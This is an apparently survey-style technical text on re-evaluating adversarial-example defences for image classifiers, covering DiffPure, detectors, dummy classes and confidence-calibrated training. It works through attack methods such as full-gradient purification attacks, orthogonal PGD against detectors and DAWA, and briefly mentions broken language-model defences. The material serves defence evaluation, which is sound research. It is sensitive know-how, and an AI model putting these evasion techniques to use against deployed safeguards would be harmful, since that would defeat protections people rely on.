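Researchers have repeatedly tested defences that use diffusion models, and estimates of their robustness have changed as attacks improved. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds noise to an input to try to mask any adversarial pattern, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. It resembles PixelDefend but uses a much better generative model. Because DiffPure is random and involves dozens of steps, an attacker faces two of the difficulties described in 2018.

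An attacker can in principle differentiate through every step, but keeping all the intermediate results takes too much memory. The DiffPure paper approximated the gradient with the adjoint method and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the approximation depends on the quality of a numerical solver. Later studies used checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) found accuracies between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise DiffPure added, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure did worse than originally reported.

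In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found faults in the checkpointing code. Rounding errors could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Earlier attacks had also averaged over too few random draws and ignored some of the routes by which the input can affect the output.

This last fault mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. All useful gradients pass through the guidance, and the original attack did not compute them. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 26% to 28% when the model classified 128 purified copies and took a majority vote. When a single wrong copy counted as a failure, accuracy fell to 3% to 4%.

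The size of that difference shows that randomness complicates the definition of robust accuracy as well as the search for adversarial examples. Suppose a defence misclassifies an altered image in one purification out of ten on average. A single test has a 10% chance of counting as a failure. If any failure in ten tests counts, the chance is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A majority vote over ten purifications would almost never fail. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that a single test understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly.

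Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, object that stopping at the first failure can make an attack look stronger than it is. They prefer to average the model's output over 50 purifications, so that the defence behaves almost deterministically. The table shows the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all at the same L∞ limit.

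| Evaluation | Gradient | How the purifications count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's authors | adjoint approximation | one purification | 70.6% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | average of 50 | 86.1% |
| Du and colleagues | full | average of 50 | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | one purification | 48.0% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | any failure in ten | 17.2% |

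The studies used between 256 and 510 images and did not all use the same classifier, so small differences between their results are not informative. But with full gradients, the estimates that do not count a single failure in ten as a defeat all lie between about 39% and 49%. This range seems a reasonable summary of how much of the original 70.6% remains under current attacks. The 17.2% figure, which does count a single failure in ten as a defeat, is the relevant one for a spam filter, where a sender can try the same picture until it gets through. Even there, it may somewhat understate the defence's robustness, because Kassis and colleagues checked for failures at every step of the attack, which made it more likely that they would find one by chance.

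BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was by far the weakest attack on DiffPure. Du and colleagues found the same with another purifier, which cleans images in 1,500 small random steps. The original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues retrained the purifier with smoother components so that they could compute full gradients, and an attack using those gradients reduced accuracy to 6.1%. The retraining explains little of the fall, since BPDA still left the retrained version at 49.8%.

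Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. The attack limits visible changes using a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an L∞ distance. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on DiffPure in practice, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to L∞ changes of at most 8/255.

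### Why adversarial training is the exception

Adversarial training has held up much better in these studies than any other defence without a proof of robustness. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, in line with the original result. Zhang and colleagues write that every other kind of empirical defence has been broken. Several of the broken defences also had versions with adversarial training, and the robustness that remained in those versions came from the adversarial training.

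| Component added to adversarial training | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Mixup inference added almost no robustness, and the other two components made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. With k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy under attack fell to 0.16%. Robustness probably fell because adversarial training can only teach a model to resist the examples it is trained on. If the added component hinders the attack used in training, those examples are too weak, and the model never learns to resist stronger ones.

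The robustness of adversarially trained models can also be overestimated, and better attacks have generally lowered their reported accuracy by a few points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, cites a finding that some training settings cause gradient masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and so make it look more robust than it is. These corrections are small compared with the collapse of the other defences, but they may be large enough to change which of two adversarially trained models appears more robust.

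### What the failure rate can and cannot tell

These failures do not establish that nearly all defences are worthless. The 2018 study comes closest to supporting a failure rate, because it covered every eligible paper at one conference, but it had only nine cases from a single year. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not pick only defences they had already broken. But they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all of them failed does not give a failure rate for defences in general. Selection is a bigger problem in the later cases, because researchers tend to attack defences with striking claims, and a failed attack is less likely to become a paper.

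In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported the same pattern for 12 defences of language models. This makes it less likely that image researchers were unlucky in their choice of ideas, but it does not provide the missing rate either.

A broken defence may still contain a useful idea. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without its cleaning step, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although its developers had trained it only on masked and reconstructed images. An ordinary network's accuracy would have fallen to zero. Tramèr and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about how the defences were evaluated and do not dismiss the techniques.

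The accuracy measured in a re-evaluation is also only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of purifiers for the web-page images that AI agents read, continued an adaptive attack to 180 iterations and lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points, though on only 20 pages. A re-evaluation may also test a different model from the one behind the original claim. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported up to 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but they had not released their largest models, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own from the public code and started from 62%. Their attack gives strong reason to doubt the 72% figure but did not test it directly.

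## Re-evaluations of defences that detect or reject attacks

If a system can reject images, an attacker must get the altered image accepted as well as misclassified. Many defences use a separate detector, which computes a suspicion score for each image and rejects the image if the score is too high. An attack that aims only for misclassification often leaves traces that a detector can learn to recognise, so testing with such an attack makes the detector look better than it is.

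Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained six detector networks on each of three datasets to tell clean images from PGD examples with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Against ordinary PGD, all 18 detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00, meaning that practically every altered image received a higher suspicion score than every clean one. When the attack was also designed to evade the detector, the area fell to 0.05 or less for 16 of the 18, meaning that altered images usually scored lower than clean ones.

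When a defence rejects inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold above one half, an attacker can both cause a misclassification and avoid rejection by maximising the probability of a wrong class. If the defence uses a separate detector instead, the attacker must control the outputs of both the classifier and the detector, and much of the difficulty is in combining the two objectives.

### Ten detectors from 2017

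Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge.

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and tries to fool both models at once.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute and hopes that the results also fool the original.

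Carlini and Wagner did not set a limit on the change. They looked for the nearest image that the classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class, and reported the average L2 distance. By this measure, a detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make much larger changes. Their attack on an undefended classifier minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x'),$$

where ℓ falls as the score of the chosen class rises relative to the others, and the constant *c* sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

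To include a detector, they treated "adversarial" as one more class. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's raw score for class *i*, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive if the detector rejects the image. The additional class gets the score

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x).$$

If the classifier's scores are 2, 8 and 5 and the detector's score is 0.5, the additional class gets 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is the highest score. If the attacker lowers the detector's score to −0.25, the additional class gets 0.75 × 8 = 6, and the second class has the highest score, 8. An image that the combined model assigns to a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the attacker can use the original attack unchanged on the combined model.

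The table shows the results for three of the detectors. One was the classifier itself, retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. Another was a small network that took the classifier's inner layers as its input. The third ran the classifier 30 times with random units switched off (a technique called dropout) and rejected images whose predictions varied.

| Detector | Dataset | Attacks detected when the attacker ignores the detector | Average L2 distance without the defence | With the defence, under a white-box attack |
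|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, while rejecting 28% of clean images | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The inner-layer detector had recognised 99% of the examples from older, simpler attacks. A zero-knowledge attacker did much better against it with a stronger attack, so the original result was partly due to the choice of attack. The extra-class defence also failed against the limited-knowledge attacker, who succeeded 98% of the time with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

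The dropout detector was the hardest to break. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples made with the combined objective that had worked on the other detectors. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a mismatch of scale. They had computed the variation from probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, and the rest of the objective from raw scores, so no value of *c* balanced the two. They then simplified the objective. They drew several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that all the copies assigned to the same wrong class. When the copies agree, the variation is small, so the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had overstated the detector's robustness.

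Carlini and Wagner conclude that an attacker who knows the defence can defeat all ten detectors. Their evidence is strong on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible even when dropout made them about five times larger. It is weaker on MNIST, where a detector that compares an image's inner activations with those of the training images raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing the changes. That distance exceeds the L2 limit of 3 that Stutz and colleagues later used for MNIST, so the detector might have been partly effective against attacks within that limit. However, an attacker who would accept any wrong class could succeed with smaller changes. The same detector was ineffective on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples resembled the training images more closely than the unaltered originals did.

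### An early defence that rejects by confidence

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, proposed rejecting low-confidence inputs and tested the idea with attacks that seek high confidence. They started from a property of adversarial training. Let ρ be the average worst-case cross-entropy loss. If an attacker can give a wrong class a probability of at least *p*, the true class has at most 1 − *p*, so the loss on that input is at least −log(1 − *p*). An average of ρ leaves room for only so many losses of that size, which gives

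$$\text{share of inputs with a wrong class at } p \text{ or more}\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}.$$

With ρ = 1, the bound is 43% for *p* = 0.9 and 22% for *p* = 0.99. Adversarial training should therefore leave few very confident mistakes, even if many unconfident ones remain. But the bound depends on the true worst-case loss, which PGD can only underestimate.

The experiment used Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. The attack followed the same procedure as MaxConfidence, using PGD with 10 random starts and 100 iterations for each wrong class.

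| L∞ limit | Wrong answers without rejection | Accepted wrong answers, τ = 0.9 | Clean images accepted, τ = 0.9 | Accepted wrong answers, τ = 0.99 | Clean images accepted, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 89.6% | 0.3% | 75.9% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

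Wu and colleagues conclude that confidence separates right from wrong answers well when the permitted change is small, but not when it is near 0.03, the limit used in training. The separation comes from adversarial training. On a network trained without it, with a limit of 0.010 and a confidence threshold of 0.99, the attacker got a wrong answer accepted on 98.9% of the images.

In the table, at a limit of 0.010 and τ = 0.9, accepted mistakes fall from 11% to 2.2%, but the model also refuses 13.3% of clean images that it would have classified correctly. Robust error with detection counts those refusals as errors, so it is at least 13.3%, which is worse than the 11% without rejection. Requiring the model to accept 99% of correctly classified images would have excluded every threshold tested.

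The attack also seems to have been too weak, although it had the right objective. With only 20 iterations of PGD, Mądry and colleagues had caused errors on about 48% of the images that this network classified correctly. Wu and colleagues' search found errors on only 34.7% at nearly the same limit, so it probably missed some confident mistakes too.

A second result in the same paper shows how such misses can make an error estimate too low. Wu and colleagues ran a different attack on 300 random test images and found wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 26 of them (8.7%). After adding a margin for sampling error, they stated that, with 90% probability, the true share was at most 18.7%. But their own PGD attack found such answers on 29.7% of correctly classified images, which is about 26% of all test images. The margin accounted only for the random choice of images, and the first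 attack's failures turned out to be a larger source of error.

### Why a weighted sum wastes effort

Most evaluations of detectors combine the two tasks into a single loss. If $L(x)$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer and $g(x)$ is low when the detector accepts the image, the attacker minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\, g(x)$$

for some fixed weight λ. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this can fail. The sum can keep falling because the image looks more and more harmless to the detector, even though the detector already accepts it and the classifier is still right. They call this perturbation waste, since the attacker has used up part of the permitted change on a task that was already complete. A different λ may fix the problem for one image and cause the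 opposite problem for another. The best weight can also change during a single search.

Their first remedy, selective PGD, checks at each step whether the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer. If it does, the step follows only the detector's gradient; otherwise, it follows only the classifier's. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and then each step undoes the one before.

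Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of each step. Suppose an image has only two pixels. The direction that most quickly fools the classifier is *u* = (4, 0), and the direction that most quickly calms the detector is *v* = (−1, 1). To work on the classifier without affecting the detector, the attacker subtracts from *u* its component along *v*:

$$u-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v=(4,0)-\frac{-4}{2}(-1,1)=(2,2).$$

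The table compares this step with some alternatives. To a first approximation, a step's progress on a task is proportional to its dot product with that task's direction.

| Step | Pixel changes | Progress on the classifier | Progress on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | (4, 0) | 16 | −4 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 5 | (−1, 5) | −4 | 6 |
| Orthogonal | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |

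The orthogonal step makes less progress on the classifier than following *u* alone, but it does not trigger the detector. Once the classifier is fooled, the attacker instead subtracts from *v* its component along *u*. This gives (0, 1), a step that makes detection less likely without changing the classifier's wrong answer. In this example, a weighted sum with λ = 2 would also give the orthogonal step (2, 2). The method can be understood as choosing a new weight at every step so that progress on one task does not undo progress on the other. If *u* and *v* point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction gives zero, and the attacker needs another method.

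### Four detectors broken

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences. The honeypot defence adds weaknesses to the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, then checks for the pattern of activations this produces. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which receives a transformed version of the image. The fourth detector uses statistics about neighbouring pixels taken from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images.

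An attack succeeds if the classifier outputs a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepts the image. The table gives the result of the better of the two methods in each case, except for steganalysis, where only orthogonal PGD was run. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for ImageNet.

| Detector | Attack success in the original evaluation | L∞ limit 0.01, 5% of clean images rejected | L∞ limit 0.031, 5% rejected | L∞ limit 0.031, 50% rejected |
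|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

At a limit of 0.031 (8/255), with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, the attacks reduced the accuracy of all four systems to 0% and the detectors caught 0% of the attacks. People usually quote this result, but at the smaller limit of 0.01, three of the four detectors still stopped some attacks. Setting the detectors to reject half of all clean images would also have stopped some, but would have made the systems unusable.

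The evidence is strongest for the first three detectors, because Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the original developers' models. They rebuilt the steganalysis detector with a small neural network as its final stage, so they tested whether the pixel statistics reveal attacks but did not test the published system itself.

Neither of their methods is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at a limit of 0.01, selective PGD succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD 37.4%. Against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, orthogonal PGD did slightly better. An evaluator should therefore run both and pool the results per image. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the attack to a new defence without first understanding how the defence works.

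### Testing detectors since 2021

Recent papers on detectors generally include the detector in the attack, but many still use a weighted sum. *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector with PGD on the classification loss minus the detection statistic, with equal weights. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four attacks, all designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports tests with both orthogonal PGD and a weighted sum. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the detector alone kept between 20.72% and 23.39% robust accuracy while rejecting 5% of clean images. The choice among these weights made little difference, so a weighted sum is not always hard to tune, and trying several weights is an easy way to check.

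A developer can also train a detector on orthogonal PGD examples. Lapid and colleagues did this with their 18 detectors, and the attack then succeeded at most 6% of the time. But attacks generally became less successful as the permitted change grew, which is one of the standard signs of a failing search, though Lapid and colleagues interpret it as better detection. By Tramèr's reduction, one of their CIFAR-10 results would also imply that a classifier exists with roughly 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, where Mądry and colleagues' network has less than 50%. The retrained detectors may be better than the old ones, but these tests don't establish by how much.

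### Dummy classes as a safe place for attacks to end

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DUCAT, a defence that gives a classifier with *K* classes another *K* outputs, one "dummy" for each real class. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network has both a "cat" and a "dummy cat" output. During training, the label for a clean image of a cat is 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, while the label for an adversarial example made from it is dummy cat. When the network is in use, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so it tries to recover the right answer rather than reject suspicious images.

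On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, adding the dummy classes to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Improving both would have been remarkable, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy as it increases robustness.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that the attacks had been pursuing the wrong goal. Let $z_i$ be the score of output *i*, let *y* be the true class, and let *y* + *K* be its dummy. A standard attack considers itself finished when

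$$z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i<0,$$

that is, when any other output beats the true class. But one of those other outputs is the dummy of the true class, which the system translates back into the right answer. The attacker really needs

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0.$$

Suppose there are three classes and the true one is class 1. An altered image gives the real classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the dummies scores of 5, 0.5 and 0. The standard margin is 2 − 5 = −3, so AutoAttack records a success. The corrected margin is 5 − 1 = 4, because the top output is dummy 1 and the user still gets the right answer. This outcome is especially likely because the network is trained to send adversarial examples to that dummy. When the evaluator then scores the system's final answer, the image counts in favour of the defence.

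Wang and colleagues considered whether an attacker could get around the dummies. They argued that even a white-box attacker would not know which dummy belongs to which class, because the translation happens outside the network and a developer could shuffle the order. But they concede that an attacker could infer the pairs by querying the system, which makes the pairing a poor secret by the standard that Carlini and colleagues set. A white-box attacker may not even need those queries. The training labels put a quarter of the probability for a clean image on its paired dummy, so the network's outputs on a few clean images should reveal the pairs.

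They also tried targeted attacks, each aimed at one randomly chosen class for 10 iterations. DUCAT kept 70.23% accuracy when the targets were real classes, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack, and they concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous. But an attacker can try all nine wrong classes and needs only one to work. Adversarial training without dummy classes kept 73.02% under targeted attacks, so DUCAT lost its advantage when the attack had to aim for a particular class.

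### The corrected attack

DAWA lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for each of these outputs, and the weight on the true class is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}.$$

The dummy gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. In the example above, with *c* = 1, the true class has a weight of about 0.05 and the dummy about 0.95, so the attack concentrates on the dummy. If the dummy's score falls below the true class's, the weight shifts back towards the true class. The attack also rescales the scores to avoid rounding errors and stops only when the corrected margin is negative. Yu and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually worked better than switching abruptly, which would let the attack lower only one of the two outputs at a time.

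The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of DAWA also targets individual wrong classes.

| Dataset and training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA with 100 iterations | Dummy classes, DAWA with 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
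| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

In every row, training with dummy classes produced a less robust model than the same training without them. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, a reported gain of about 12 percentage points became a loss of about 17. AutoAttack used 4,900 iterations, and DAWA lowered accuracy further than it did after only three, so the earlier evaluation did not fail for lack of computing time. Going from 100 to 1,000 iterations and adding targets lowered accuracy by only another 2.5 points.

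In all these cases, the defence had to protect the final answer that the user receives, but the evaluators measured something else. The detectors' developers had counted how often the detectors recognised attacks on an unprotected classifier. A weighted sum can improve while the classifier is still right, and AutoAttack counted images as successes when they had only moved from a class to its dummy. Evaluators can catch the last kind of error by running every image that the attack records as a success through the complete system, including the detector, the threshold and any translation of the output. If the system rejects many of those images or classifies them correctly, the attack was optimising the wrong objective, and more iterations are unlikely to help.

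## The confidence-calibrated adversarial training experiment

Developers of defences that reject inputs have seldom tried hard to get wrong answers past their own rejection rules. Stutz and colleagues did so with CCAT, which they presented at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019). They reported errors separately for each attack, with and without the confidence threshold, so readers can work out how much each part of the evaluation contributed to the result. The figures come from the attacks used in 2020, and stronger attacks have since found more errors.

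The experiment used models trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with only L∞ perturbations during training. The main comparison is with conventional adversarial training in which half of each batch is clean and half adversarial. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) splits its batches the same way, so the two methods differ mainly in what the model is trained to predict for the adversarial half.

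### A target that depends on distance

Conventional adversarial training gives an altered image the label of the original, however large the change is. CCAT gives it a mixture of that label and the uniform distribution, which assigns the same probability to every class. With $e_y$ for the distribution that puts all probability on the true class and $u$ for the uniform distribution over the *K* classes, the target is

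$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\,u,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big\{1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\epsilon\big\}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

A clean image has λ = 1, so its target is the ordinary label. At the edge of the permitted region, λ is 0 and the target is the uniform distribution. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target changes from the label to the uniform distribution, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10.

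That makes the fall very steep. For a change of half the budget, λ is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the true class then has a target probability of 0.001 + 0.999/10, or about 0.101, and each wrong class has 0.0999. The model is therefore trained to give almost equal probability to every class for such an image. The table gives the target at other distances.

| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class |
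|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On SVHN, where the threshold τ was about 0.6, the target drops below τ at about 5.7% of the budget. This is a change of 0.0017 per pixel value, less than half a step on the usual 0–255 scale. A model that had learned its targets perfectly would therefore reject nearly every adversarial change that an image file can store, including those that leave the correct class with the highest confidence. The target's steep drop is probably also why Chen and colleagues could make a CCAT model reject almost any MNIST digit with a tiny change.

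Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and set half of them aside as clean examples with their ordinary labels.
2. For each image in the other half, search for the permitted change that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
3. Measure the size of the change that the search found, and compute λ and the target from it.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the targets, over both halves.

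Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on an altered image *x̃* can be split into two parts:

$$L(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})=-\lambda\log f_y(\tilde{x})\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(\tilde{x}).$$

The part weighted by λ is the usual loss for the true class. The other part is smallest when all classes have equal probability, and it grows quickly as the model assigns high probability to any one class. For changes beyond about a fifth of the budget, this second part makes up nearly all of the loss.

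### Why uncertainty is easier to teach

Adversarial training tends to increase the error on clean images, and Stutz and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose the data consist of only two images, A and B, exactly ε apart, so an attacker can turn each into the other. A belongs to class 1 and makes up 70% of the data, while B belongs to class 2 and makes up 30%.

With half-clean adversarial training, the training examples at B's position are clean copies of B, with a weight of 0.3 and the label 2, and altered copies of A, with a weight of 0.7 and the label 1. The optimal model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 there, so it misclassifies every clean B and has a clean error of 30%. In CCAT, the altered copies of A have a uniform target, so they add 0.35 to each class. Class 2 then has a total of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, and the model classifies B correctly. At A's position,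 the altered copies of B add 0.15 to each class, which gives class 1 a total of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The model therefore classifies A correctly too, and its clean error is zero.

However, only the clean error improves. An attacker who turns A into B still gets "class 2" with a confidence of 0.65. A genuine B gets the same confidence because the two images are identical, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other. The example explains why CCAT might be more accurate on ordinary images but gives no reason to expect better robustness at the distance used in training.

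The results on clean images match the example. Without a threshold, CCAT had a clean error of 10.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.6% for half-clean adversarial training and 8.3% for a normally trained network.

Stutz and colleagues also expected low confidence to carry over to changes that were not used in training. A model that has low confidence at the edge of the permitted region may well have low confidence beyond it, and this is the right response to a strange image whichever class it came from. The original label cannot be extended outward indefinitely in the same way, because an image of a cat, changed enough, becomes an image of a truck. The training loss does not enforce low confidence beyond the permitted region, so they could only hope that networks would generalise this way.

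### The PGD-Conf attack

Stutz and colleagues tested the model with an attack called PGD-Conf, which maximises the highest probability of any wrong class, the same objective as in step 2 of the training. PGD-Conf adds momentum and backtracking to ordinary PGD.

1. Start either at the clean image or at a random point. For a random point, draw a random direction and then a size between 0 and ε.
2. Project the change onto the permitted region, compute the objective, and save the image if its value is the highest so far.
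3. Compute the gradient of the objective and take its sign for every pixel value.
4. Combine it with the direction of earlier steps. With a momentum of 0.9, the new direction is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current signs.
5. Try a step of size γ in this direction, project it, and compute the objective at the new point.
6. If the objective has risen, keep the step. If not, go back to the previous point and divide γ by a fixed factor.
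7. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of iterations and return the best image saved.

Momentum stops the search from reacting too strongly to a single odd gradient. If a pixel value has been moving steadily upward, its entry in the direction is close to 1. One gradient with the opposite sign lowers it to about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the pixel keeps moving upward, but slightly more slowly.

Backtracking shortens the step after a failure, which ordinary PGD with a fixed step cannot do. A CCAT model's confidence can change a great deal over a short distance, so a step that is too long can pass over a small region of confident mistakes. The example code released by Stutz and colleagues starts with a step of 0.05 for MNIST, one sixth of the limit. The training target for the true class falls from 1 to about 0.25 over that distance from a clean image. The code divides the step by 1.5 after each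 failure, so five failures reduce it to about 0.007 and ten to less than 0.001.

However, backtracking can leave the search stuck at a local maximum, because it never accepts a step that lowers the objective. Every step from there is rejected, γ keeps shrinking, and the remaining iterations achieve almost nothing. Another run from a different point may do better, which is one reason restarts matter so much against CCAT. With backtracking, the last point kept is also the best one, so saving the best image separately matters mainly for the version of PGD without backtracking, which the code also provides.

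Drawing the L∞ size of each random starting perturbation separately spreads the starts over the whole range of distances from the clean image, including short distances where the model is still confident. With the more obvious method of changing each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, almost every start would have an L∞ size close to ε, where CCAT has taught the model to give nearly uniform answers. An SVHN image has 3,072 values, and the chance that all of them change by less than 99% of ε is $0.99^{3072}$, or about one in 26 trillion.

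### Eighty-four runs and 5,000 random samples

PGD-Conf was one of seven attacks that they ran within the L∞ limit.

| Attack | Runs per image |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy (PGD-CE) | 50 |
| PGD-Conf | 11 |
| Query-limited | 11 |
| Simple | 10 |
| Square | 1 |
| Geometry | 1 |
| Random sampling | 5,000 samples |

The query-limited attack estimates a gradient from the model's outputs on many slightly different images. Simple and Square try random changes and keep those that improve the objective, with Square altering whole square patches at a time. Stutz and colleagues report adapting both white-box and black-box attacks to maximise confidence.

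They pooled the runs for each of the 1,000 test images, so an image counted in a model's favour only if the model withstood all 84 searches and all 5,000 random changes on that image.

The 84 runs tested CCAT less thoroughly than their number suggests. Fifty of them used cross-entropy. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that all the PGD-CE runs together gave a thresholded robust error of 2.6% for CCAT, including images the model gets wrong without any attack. The eleven PGD-Conf runs gave 38.5%. Pooling all seven attacks gave 39.1%, so the other 73 runs and the random samples added only 0.6 percentage points, or about six images.

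On CIFAR-10, the other attacks added more. PGD-Conf alone found 63.0%, and the pooled figure was 68.4%. A perfect search for the most confident mistake would have left very little for the others to find, so the 5.4-point gap means that PGD-Conf missed some confident mistakes. Some images probably had mistakes that all seven attacks missed.

### Results under the training attack

The table gives the thresholded robust error at 99% TPR, pooled over all the attacks, for the same L∞ limits as in training.

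| Dataset | L∞ limit | CCAT | Half-clean adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 68.4% | 62.7% |

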